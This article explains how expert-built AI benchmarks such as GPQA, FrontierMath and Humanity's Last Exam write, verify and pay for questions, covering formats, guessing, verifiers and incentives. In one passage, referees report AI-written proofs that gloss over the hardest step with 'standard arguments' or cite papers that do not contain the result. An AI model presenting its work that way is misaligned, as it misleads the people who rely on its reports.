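# How experts write and check the questions in hard AI benchmarks: GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

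## What expert-built benchmarks are and who takes part

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. AI developers and outside testers run different models on the same set and compare the results. Most question-and-answer benchmarks use an answer key, which is the answer recorded as correct for each question. A program or a second AI model compares each response with the key, and the score is usually the percentage that match. In an expert-built benchmark, specialists write new questions close to the limit of what people in their field know. Most of these specialists hold a doctorate or another graduate degree, or are working towards one. GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are prominent examples.

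Organisers turned to specialists because older tests no longer showed which of the leading models was better. For some years the usual measure of a model's general knowledge was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test across dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Leading models then passed 90% on it, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give as a reason for building a harder test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that they reveal little about which model is better. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. Two models that score 96% and 97% differ by ten questions, so the faulty questions alone could account for the gap. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, now puts GPQA in the same position as MMLU, since leading models match or exceed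 human performance on both.

Collecting questions from the internet or having an AI model generate them is cheaper than hiring specialists. In a post on NYU's website, GPQA's designer argues that these shortcuts make it easier to reach high agreement on the answers but often make a benchmark lose its validity, meaning that it no longer measures what its users care about. This is a practitioner's judgement, and the post does not compare the methods side by side.

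Benchmark organisers are often machine-learning researchers who, unlike a school exam board, know less about each subject than the people who write the questions. An organiser who receives a problem in algebraic geometry cannot work through it to check the answer key, and has to judge the key by how other people and AI models respond to the problem.

If a second expert independently gives the same answer as the key, that is evidence that the question has one correct answer, though the expert may have reached it by faulty reasoning. If the second expert gives a different answer, the key may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, or the expert may have made a mistake. The designer points out in the NYU post that even experts in the same subfield can know quite different things. An AI model's failure is even harder to interpret, because the model will be marked wrong both when a question is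 too hard for it and when it correctly answers an easy question that has a wrong key.

### The roles, and one question's path through them

Six roles recur in these projects, though a given project may leave some of them out:

- Question writer: the expert who composes a question, its answer key and an explanation of the answer.
- Expert validator: a second expert in the same field, who answers the question without seeing the key.
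- Reviewer: an expert who scores the question against written criteria, without necessarily solving it.
- Non-expert validator: a skilled person from another field, who tries the question with access to the web.
- Organiser: a member of the team that designs the process, recruits the others and decides which questions go in.
- Auditor: someone who checks questions afresh after collection, usually on a sample.

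An invented example, easier than most real questions, shows how these people depend on each other. A chemist writes: "How many signals does the carbon-13 NMR spectrum of cis-1,2-dimethylcyclohexane show?" NMR is a laboratory technique in which carbon atoms with different surroundings produce separate signals. The molecule is a ring of six carbon atoms with two more attached. The chemist offers the options 3, 4, 6 and 8, and marks 8 as correct. She writes in her explanation that the ring is puckered, with one attached carbon pointing along the ring's axis and the other outwards, so no two of the eight atoms have the same surroundings.

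In a step called model screening, the organiser, a computer scientist, gives the draft question to several AI models, intending to keep only questions that they get wrong. All the models answer 4, which differs from the chemist's answer, so the organiser keeps the draft. The organiser cannot tell whether the models or the chemist missed something.

An expert validator then also answers 4 and writes down why. At room temperature, the ring flips between two mirror-image shapes many thousands of times a second. The flips swap the carbon atoms in pairs, so the instrument records an average for each pair and shows four signals instead of eight. The question writer had been thinking of a cold sample, in which the ring flips too slowly for the signals to merge. Both chemists understand the molecule correctly, but the wording allows two answers, so the writer adds "at −100 °C". A second expert validator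 sees only the new version and answers 8.

The models had given the right answer to the original wording as most chemists would read it, so their failure in the earlier screening was not evidence that the question was difficult. The organiser runs them again on the revised wording, and they still answer 4. A reviewer then checks whether the question states every condition the answer depends on, has a single answer and needs graduate-level knowledge. Three non-expert validators, all with doctorates in other subjects, each search the web for half an hour. Two find an account of the room-temperature spectrum and choose 4, while the third picks 8. The organiser counts the question as Google-proof, meaning hard for a skilled outsider to answer even with web search.

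The organiser has done no chemistry at any point. They accept the question because of one matching answer from an expert, one disagreement with a good explanation, a favourable review and a pattern of failures by outsiders and models. After the benchmark's release, an auditor, a chemist who wasn't involved in the collection, draws this question in a sample, works it out from the beginning and gets 8. If the first validator had been less careful, or the organiser had dismissed the answer of 4 as a mistake, the auditor would have been the first to discover that the question had two answers.

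Checking can take more of the experts' time than writing. The NYU post gives a rough breakdown for GPQA: 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each of two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of three non-expert validators. Checking therefore takes an hour and a half of the two hours per question. The non-experts spent longer than planned, averaging over 35 minutes per question, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses.

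### Three datasets

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". David Rein and seven colleagues presented it at the first Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The paper reports that skilled outsiders got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most published scores refer to a subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond. According to the designer, a question entered Diamond if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Besides measuring knowledge and reasoning in the three sciences, GPQA was meant for studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their position resembles that of an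 outsider who can't answer a question even with a search engine.

FrontierMath, created in 2024 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, covers only mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which span most major branches of the subject. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. An update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left the dataset with 338 problems in four tiers of difficulty, 295 of them in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* places the first three tiers between undergraduate problems and exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and describes Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private.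 However, OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, funded the work and has exclusive access to part of the dataset.

Humanity's Last Exam is by far the broadest of the three. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI released it in January 2025 in direct response to saturation, and Scale Labs says it is meant to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, computer science and the humanities, and some require the model to read an image as well as text. Epoch AI, in an outside account, counts nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions in 50 countries. The paper's author list separates the organising team at the two institutions, who run the process, from the "dataset contributors", who know the subjects. A version appeared in *Nature* on 29 January 2026 as *A benchmark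 of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, with the two organisations and a consortium of contributors as its authors.

The three projects divided the work differently:

| | GPQA | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts in biology, physics and chemistry | Expert mathematicians | Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly academics and graduate degree holders |
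| Who checks | Two expert validators and three non-expert validators per question | Expert mathematicians | Expert reviewers, in two rounds |
| Do models screen drafts? | None described | None described | Yes, before human review |
| How people are paid | For their time, with bonuses | No terms in the dataset description | Prizes, and credit as authors |

The difference in checking matters most for the answer keys. Two experts independently answered every GPQA question, so the organisers could compare their answers with the key. Reviewers on Humanity's Last Exam could approve a question without solving it, which makes it possible to process far more questions but gives weaker evidence that any one key is correct.

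Among recent models, GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5 scores 94% on GPQA Diamond, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when that benchmark came out, as Zollicoffer and colleagues note. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best results that R&D World (2026) listed in June were 64.7% with tools and 59.0% without, both from Anthropic's Mythos models. OpenAI now calls FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated, and Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated too.

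Independent testers have also begun to replace some of these benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, lists both GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that set in November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

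## Choosing a question format and a way to check answers

Before anyone writes a question, the organisers have to decide what counts as an answer and who or what will check it. That decision determines how much expert time a question takes and whether experts must spend it again for every model. It also limits what a benchmark can ask about. Checking ranges from a program looking at which of four options a model picked to mathematicians spending hours reading a proof.

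### Multiple choice and the odds of a lucky guess

A program can score GPQA's four-option questions by comparing letters, so testing another model takes no expert time. But experts have to do extra work to write wrong options that each seem plausible to someone who half understands the subject. Weak options can make a hard question easy. In the invented carbon-13 question, a reader who knows only that either all eight carbon atoms pair up or none do can rule out 3 and 6, and then has an even chance of guessing correctly between 4 and 8. The format also doesn't show whether a model would have produced the answer without seeing it in a list.

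Some question writers use multiple choice because answers in their field can't be proved correct. According to Phan and colleagues, contributors to Humanity's Last Exam sometimes asked for the most plausible of the options. The answer marked correct is then only the best of those listed, and an expert who also considers answers outside the list may reject it.

The best-known weakness of multiple-choice questions is guessing. Someone who picks at random among *m* equally likely answers has a chance *p* = 1/*m* of being right. The chance of being wrong in all of *k* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of being right at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Questions without options can be open to guessing too. One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and a guesser could rule out large numbers such as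 400. The last row of the table assumes that the guesser has narrowed such an answer to the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| Possible answers | One attempt | Three attempts | Six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 58% | 82% |
| Five options | 20% | 49% | 74% |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 10% | 27% | 47% |

The effect of guessing depends on how testers score repeated attempts. A guesser's expected score on four-option questions stays at 25% if they average the results, but rises to 82% if they count a question as solved when any of six attempts succeeds. Real attempts are rarely independent, though, because a model that has misunderstood a question tends to choose the same wrong option again. Lucky guesses also affect model screening, so Phan and colleagues let a multiple-choice draft through even if one of the models got it right, but rejected an exact-match draft if any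 model did.

Guessing also inflates ordinary scores. A person who knows a share *x* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options scores *x* + (1 − *x*)/4 on average. By this simple model, the skilled outsiders who scored 34% on GPQA knew about 12% of the answers. The effect is smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 24% of the questions are multiple choice, each with at least five options. Guessing on those adds at most 4.8 percentage points to the expected total. GPT-4o (2.7%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (4.6%) scored below that in the first published results, partly because the organisers had kept questions that these models got wrong.

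### Short exact answers

The other 76% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam are exact-match, meaning the model has to supply a short answer of its own. The writer doesn't need to come up with wrong options but has to specify the form of the correct answer. A sample chemistry question asks for the type of reaction at each of three steps and specifies the notation for the answer, including the square brackets.

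The same correct answer can be written in different ways, so Phan and colleagues had an AI model, o3-mini, judge whether each response was equivalent to the answer key. They instructed it not to solve the problem. In their example, the key is a fraction built from cosines, the response is a ratio of cotangents, and the judge uses a half-angle identity to find them equal. The judge may also accept a number within a small margin of the key.

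Errors in the comparison can make a question look harder than it is. The organisers warned reviewers that the automatic check during submission sometimes marked a model's correct answer as wrong, and asked them to look at the model's answer themselves. Rounding also causes problems. Reviewers were supposed to have numerical answers cut to two or three decimals at most, but an early audit still found questions that were imprecise because they relied on rounded values. Exact matching also gives no credit for sound reasoning with a slip at the end, and full credit for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. When writers saw a model reach the correct answer by bad reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged them to change the question, for example by adding options.

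### What a writer submits to Humanity's Last Exam

A submission had five parts: the question, the answer, a detailed rationale, the academic subject, and the writer's name and institution. For a multiple-choice question, the answer part listed all the options, with the correct one marked. The organisers asked for names and institutions to keep contributors accountable and the answers accurate.

The question had to be the writer's original work or a non-trivial synthesis of published information. Unpublished research was welcome, but reviewers gave a score of zero to anything a web search would turn up. The question also had to be precise, with one objectively correct answer that specialists in the field would accept. Writers had to explain unusual jargon and include a date in questions about law, such as "as of 2024", because the answer could change. Most questions were supposed to require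 graduate-level expertise or very specific knowledge, though the reviewers' instructions allowed a handful of riddles and film trivia questions.

Humanity's Last Exam banned questions that were open-ended, depended on personal interpretation or related to weapons of mass destruction. Reviewers also gave a score of zero to questions about what is ethical. They usually rejected questions that began with "Give a proof of" or "Explain why", because no automatic check could score the answers.

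The rationale matters most to a reviewer who doesn't have time to solve the question. With only an answer key, the reviewer must either work out the answer or take it on trust. With a written solution, they can check a step that looks doubtful and the reference behind it, or find a condition that the writer used but left out of the question. In the carbon-13 example, the chemist's explanation described a ring fixed in one shape, and a reviewer who read it would have had reason to ask about the temperature. The organisers told reviewers to ask for more detail if a rationale was unclear, and in subjects such as philosophy to look for a book, paper or standard theory that supported it.

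A rationale can also mislead, because a reader who follows the writer's steps may repeat the writer's mistake. It helps only to the extent that someone reads it, and reviewers on Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes.

### Mathematical answers returned as code

FrontierMath makes lucky guesses almost impossible by asking for answers that are hard to narrow down. The model can reason at length and run Python code, then submits a Python function called answer() that must return the result within 30 seconds. Epoch AI tells the model what type of object to return, often an integer or an algebraic expression that software can handle. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer scores the same as a missing one.

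*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a stricter version of the rule. Its author, one of thirty mathematicians flown to Berkeley in May 2025 to write problems, reports that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question. There are 9 × 10^19 whole numbers with exactly 20 digits, so a million random guesses would almost certainly all be wrong. Epoch AI's description of the answer types is looser, so this stricter rule may not apply to the whole dataset.

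According to the same essay, the organisers wanted numerical answers because nobody has to check a proof, which makes a benchmark of hundreds of problems feasible. This shifts work to the question writer, who must turn a piece of theory into a calculation with one definite result and do that calculation correctly. A long answer doesn't protect against the writer's mistakes, because the program compares each response with the answer key without checking the key itself.

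A correct number also doesn't show that the model solved the problem as the writer intended. Suppose a problem asks for the 10,000th term of a sequence. A mathematician would derive a general formula and prove it, but a model with Python could compute the first thirty terms, fit a formula to them and extrapolate. If the pattern holds, the model gets full marks without proving the formula. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) gives such shortcuts as a reason to ask for proofs instead.

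### Programs that test solutions to unsolved problems

A benchmark doesn't need an answer key if its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark separate from FrontierMath, consists of math problems that were unsolved when they were chosen. At the end of July 2026 it had 50 problems, each with its own verifier, a program that checks solutions.

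One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s. For any two different rows, multiplying the entries column by column and adding up the products must give zero. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search by brute force, but a program can check a proposed grid by testing only 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and the company's model Claude.

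In *About FrontierMath*, its FAQ for the benchmark, Epoch AI says that both the problems and the verifiers are labour-intensive to create and that paying mathematicians is its main cost. It tests each verifier on related problems with known solutions and has people and AI models review the code.

Verification can still fail. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems, one about surfaces and one about knots, because their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In September it withdrew another after losing confidence that any counterexample would be small enough for the program to check. A verifier could also accept an incorrect solution, since some accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. For example, a program that quickly factors certain very large integers would almost certainly contain a new idea, but that success would not prove that it works in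 general. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, expects that some verifiers may test something weaker than the stated problem or have a flaw that a model can exploit. In his commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, he concludes that human review will remain essential. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

Some of the problems may also have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties but can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable. Failing one of these doesn't show a weakness in the model, and nobody knows the highest possible score.

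Proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, avoid several of these difficulties. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a Lean proof or disproof of each conjecture. A problem is therefore still fair if its conjecture is false, and one general checker replaces dozens of custom programs. However, a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, often because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that these scores could considerably understate the models' mathematical ability. Epoch AI had decided against Lean for Open Problems partly because it wanted to measure mathematical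 ability separately from the ability to translate arguments into Lean.

### Proofs that experts grade

Mathematicians usually present new results as proofs in ordinary language, and some benchmarks have experts read such proofs. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that arose in contributors' research and that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) presented ten problems in February without a formal grading scheme and left the assessment to human experts. The Harvard writer Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the AI-written solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

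The organisers ran the grading of the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each contributor submitted a complete proof of at most eight pages and a statement on its novelty, its strategy and the difficulty of the problem. One expert refereed each human solution, and some contributors revised theirs as a result. Four AI systems then produced 39 solutions. Thirty paid referees met at Harvard for two days to grade them, with two or three referees per solution, and were not told which system had written each one. The grading took about a day and a half of expert time per solution, and the organisers need fresh grading for every new system.

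Referees gave each solution one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two were passing grades. The organisers told referees to count a flaw as minor if they were so confident a competent specialist could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called reading AI-written proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Referees often found proofs that gave routine steps in meticulous detail but covered the hardest step with only a phrase such as "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result.

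Experts also disagree about the same proof. To build a test for automatic proof checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) started with the 39 solutions. It dropped one system's solutions because they contained so many errors, which left 29 or 30, and then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed.

For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and had referees score correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. It also introduced negative scores, so a wrong answer scored worse than no answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, two more than in the previous round, according to First Proof (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that both the problems and the scoring rubric had changed, which makes the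 gain hard to interpret. A fixed answer key avoids only the change in scoring.

IMProofBench, a private set of 77 problems from Schmitt and colleagues, combines proofs with exact answers. In one example, the main task is to find a closed formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind in terms of a parameter *g*. Follow-up subquestions ask for the number when *g* is 3, 8 and 10,000, which a program checks. The problem's author grades the main answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it. One model's formula still required a sum from 1 to *g*, so it wasn't closed, and the grader gave it 2.

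Having a problem's author grade the answers avoids the need to recruit referees, but usually only one person then decides the score. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade a small sample, the graders gave the same score in 56.2% of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. Authors also sometimes lack time to grade new models on old problems, so the published comparison uses statistical estimates for some missing scores.

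Subquestions bring back the risk of guessing if the writer isn't careful. IMProofBench's guide for writers includes an example with three yes-or-no subquestions, which ask whether a statement holds for all finite groups, all finite cyclic groups and all finite abelian groups. Every cyclic group is abelian, so only four combinations of answers are logically possible. A guesser who knows this has a one-in-four chance of getting all three right, compared with one in eight for someone who guesses each answer independently at random.

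### The kinds of knowledge that fit

All the automatic formats favour questions with short, definite answers. A historian can ask for a date and a philosopher can ask what a standard theory implies, but neither can ask for a judgement, such as why a government fell or whether the theory is right. Phan and colleagues accept this limit. They say a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research.

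Epoch AI also acknowledges, in its FAQ for Open Problems, that the need for a verifier biases the kinds of mathematics in the benchmark. The answers must be concrete objects or algorithms, which favours combinatorics and number theory and excludes many important questions. Dan Romik, another member of the editorial board, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The format would suit a counterexample to the hypothesis but not a proof of it. Epoch AI adds that AI may turn out to be especially good at problems that a program can check, in which case success on the benchmark would be little evidence of ability in the rest of mathematics.

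IMProofBench partly measures the difference, because the same models answer both kinds of question. GPT-5.4, the strongest model that Schmitt and colleagues tested, scored 75% on the subquestions of 40 problems but gave a complete solution to an estimated 49% of a larger set of 62. Across models, the correlation between subquestion scores and proof grades was 0.51, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch must come from the graders, who often differ by a point on the same proof. Schmitt and colleagues consider exact answers a useful proxy for ability but think finer distinctions need human grading.

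## Recruiting experts and paying them

These formats all depend on people with research-level knowledge who will spend hours writing or checking questions. GPQA's designer found such people hard to recruit. Most people with the deepest expertise already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income, so organisers have to rely partly on their interest in evaluating AI. Some experts work unpaid, as contributors in Leipzig did for a mathematics benchmark in 2026. GPQA paid people for their time, Humanity's Last Exam held a contest, and FrontierMath paid for finished problems.

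### Payment by the hour

GPQA paid its experts almost $100 an hour on average. The dataset cost about $120,000, not counting the designer's salary. At $100 an hour, the roughly two hours of expert time per question cost $200, of which $50 goes to the writer and $150 to the five validators.

Dividing $120,000 by the 448 questions in the main set gives a higher figure, about $268 per question. The difference could come from the non-expert validators, who took over 35 minutes each instead of 20. At the average rate, their extra time would add $75 to the cost of each question.

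For Diamond, the subset of 198 questions, the same calculation gives about $606. This is the better guide for anyone planning a similar benchmark, because most published scores use Diamond and the organisers had to pay for writing and checking 250 other questions to find the ones that qualified.

Paying only by the hour leaves the financial risk with the organisers, because a writer earns the same whether a question passes its checks or fails. The writer has no financial reason to hide doubts about an answer, but also none to attempt a harder question. More thorough work is expensive. At ten hours of expert time per question, a set of 448 would cost about $450,000, and GPQA's designer can imagine costs reaching $1 million or more.

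### A contest with prizes and authorship

Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. The organisers chose the winners. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions therefore earned no money. Phan and colleagues also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone who had a question accepted.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had poor odds of winning a prize. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts to get a question past the AI models, of which about 13,000 succeeded. If those 13,000 questions had all been equally likely to win, each would have had a 1 in 260 chance of $5,000 and a 1 in 26 chance of $500, for average winnings of about $38 per question. A GPQA writer earned about $50 for half an hour's work, with no risk.

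Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were more likely to earn authorship than a cash prize. Roughly one in five of the 13,000 questions made it into the public set, and a single accepted question gave its writer a place on the author list. Authorship costs the organisers nothing. It is worth most to people whose careers depend on publications, and probably less to a practising lawyer or an engineer in industry. That may help explain why most contributors were professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

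A second accepted question added no further credit, so a writer who wanted only authorship could stop after one question that was good enough. The prizes gave writers a reason to write more questions and better ones. People who audited the questions are also listed as authors, under a separate heading.

### Fees for finished problems

Epoch AI's job advert for FrontierMath, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered $300 for the easiest questions that met its criteria and up to $1,000 for the hardest. Full-time writers would also get a flat $2,000 a month. Epoch AI expected a full-time writer to make about $10,000 a month and to deliver 30 to 100 questions over the whole project. Applicants needed a doctorate in mathematics or an equivalent background, and experience of solving hard problems with code. At the time, Epoch AI was planning a benchmark of around 1,000 questions,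 about three times as many as FrontierMath now has, so the fees it eventually paid may have differed.

A writer would earn $30,000 in fees for delivering either 100 of the easiest questions or 30 of the hardest. If a hard question takes more than about three times as long to write as an easy one, writers earn more per hour from easy ones. The advert also required writers to review each other's questions, but the fees depended only on the questions they delivered, so only the flat $2,000 covered their reviewing time. That gave them a reason to review quickly, but it doesn't show that they did, and the errors that Epoch AI addressed in 42% of the problems in 2026 could have had many other causes.

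Organisers also have to pay the people who run the project. Another advert, *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, offered $200,000 a year for a job of about seven months, which comes to roughly $117,000, or $390 for each of the 300 problems OpenAI commissioned. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Epoch AI's adverts to estimate the total cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. The upper figure is probably too high, because it is based on 1,000 problems and 60 full-time writers, whereas Epoch AI advertised for up to three.

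The reward rose to $7,500 for each research-level problem in Tier 4, but a mathematician earned it only if OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve the problem, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty mathematicians finished the set at the Berkeley meeting in May 2025. Epoch AI offered them a travel stipend and an award for the best problem, which judges would choose for its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to resist AI. The group found ten problems that o4-mini couldn't solve.

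Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and one of the judges, gave the model a problem that he says experts would recognise as an open question in number theory. The model solved it correctly in about ten minutes. Under the Tier 4 rule, the writer of a problem like that earns nothing, even though the problem is sound and original.

For its later benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI bases the fee on the work involved, which depends mostly on how complicated the verifier is. Model failure would be a poor basis for payment for these problems, since no person had solved them either.

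### What data companies pay

Benchmark organisers now compete for experts with companies that sell training data to AI developers. One of the largest is Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that hires professionals on contract, mainly to write tasks and grade AI models' work. Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Mercor's website gave an average rate of $86 an hour, with advertised rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. The company was then paying out about $2 million a day. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half of work at January's average rate.

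Some specialists are offered much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. A month later, Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) described platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. Rates vary widely between companies. In early December, the median advertised rate for people in the US working in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

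Question writing can pay less than these rates. Mercor's *Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist* role offers $61 to $77 an hour to people with a doctorate or close to one. Writers must supply one correct answer, nine plausible wrong ones, a step-by-step solution and up to five academic references. Mercor offers the same range to people who verify questions.

In another advert, Mercor set the hourly rate by the writer's record in mathematics competitions. It offered $85 to gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and $50 to participants who won nothing. This is simple to administer, but it bases pay on past success at solving problems, regardless of how well the person writes them.

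At these prices, a benchmark's cost depends heavily on its subject. If an organiser used GPQA's process for civil rights law, each question would take the writer and two expert validators an hour in total, at $400, and the three outsiders another hour in total, at $100. A set of 448 questions would cost about $224,000, nearly twice as much as GPQA.

### How a payment rule can reward mistakes

The amounts paid matter less for quality than the conditions attached to them. In a hypothetical example, a writer values an hour of work at $50 and can earn $500 per question. A sound, hard question takes four hours to write. An easy question takes one hour, and so does a faulty question whose answer key is wrong because the writer didn't check the calculation.

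Under a model-failure rule, the organiser pays if none of the test models gives the answer in the key. Under an expert-agreement rule, the organiser pays if both expert validators give the answer in the key and the non-expert validators don't. The table shows the writer's profit after subtracting the value of their time, assuming the experts answer correctly and the models and non-experts can answer only the easy question.

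| Question | Value of the writer's time | Profit under the model-failure rule | Profit under the expert-agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | $200 | $300 | $300 |
| Easy | $50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Faulty | $50 | $450 | −$50 |

The model-failure rule makes the faulty question the most profitable of the three. It earns the writer $450 for an hour's work, compared with $75 an hour for the sound one. The writer doesn't have to be dishonest, since someone who makes an honest mistake can see the models fail and take this as a sign of difficulty. Faulty questions also pass the screening more easily than sound ones, whatever the writers earn.

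Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 both had human reviewers or judges assess the questions, in addition to testing them on models. In the example, suppose reviewers reject a faulty question with probability *q* and always approve a sound one. The careless writer's average profit is then 500(1 − *q*) − 50 dollars for an hour's work, which stays above the careful writer's $75 an hour until *q* reaches 75%. Reviewers who don't have time to solve the questions may not catch that many of the faulty ones.

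The expert-agreement rule is unfair to writers when the experts make mistakes. Across all the questions collected for GPQA, expert validators chose the answer in the writer's key 65% of the time. If each validator in the example independently had a 65% chance of answering the sound question correctly, both would do so only 42% of the time. The writer's average profit would fall from $300 to $11, so a sensible writer would avoid the hardest questions.

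The organiser could pay when at least one validator matches the key, which would bring the average profit on the sound question back up to $239. But this would make mistakes profitable again if the questions have four options. If two validators can't understand a faulty question and guess, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them picks the option marked as correct. The faulty question then brings an average profit of $169 for one hour of work, while the sound one brings $239 for four. As a compromise, the organiser could use GPQA's condition for Diamond as the payment rule and accept a single matching answer only if the other expert had made a clear mistake.

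### Paying people to check

A flat fee per question encourages validators to finish quickly. Hourly pay removes that pressure but gives them no financial reason to think harder. A large enough bonus for a correct answer gives them that reason. If 15 extra minutes, worth $25 at GPQA's average rate, would raise a validator's chance of success from 60% to 80%, the bonus must exceed $125 to make the extra effort financially worthwhile.

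GPQA's large bonuses were one reason its non-experts worked longer than planned. Their effort matters because a non-expert's wrong answer is evidence that a question is difficult only if the non-expert tried hard to answer it.

Paying expert validators a bonus for correct answers is riskier. The organiser can't judge the answers, so validators earn the bonus by matching the answer key, even though their job is to check whether the key is right. In the carbon-13 example, the first validator gave the best answer to the original wording and would have lost the bonus. Validators who notice this have a reason to guess what the writer had in mind, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the key is right. An organiser can reduce the problem by paying the same bonus to validators who demonstrate a fault in the question.

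Organizers can also combine a guaranteed payment with a prize. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, held to measure how well people do on FrontierMath problems, offered every participant $150 for four and a half hours, about $33 an hour, and divided another $10,000 among the top performers. The guaranteed sum makes it worthwhile to take part, and the prize gives strong participants a reason to keep working until the end.

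### Secrecy

Writers of private questions also accept restrictions on how they work. If a FrontierMath problem or its solution appeared online, an AI company could train a model on it, even by accident. The advert for question writers therefore ruled out any service that might store the material on outside servers, including Slack, Discord and Google Drive. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, contractors signed non-disclosure agreements; they also had to avoid discussing the problems by email or using Overleaf (a website for writing papers together) or Colab (Google's service for running code).

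Tier 4 had similar terms. Its mathematicians signed a non-disclosure agreement that allowed them to communicate only through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Scientific American. The concern was that an AI model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems from it.

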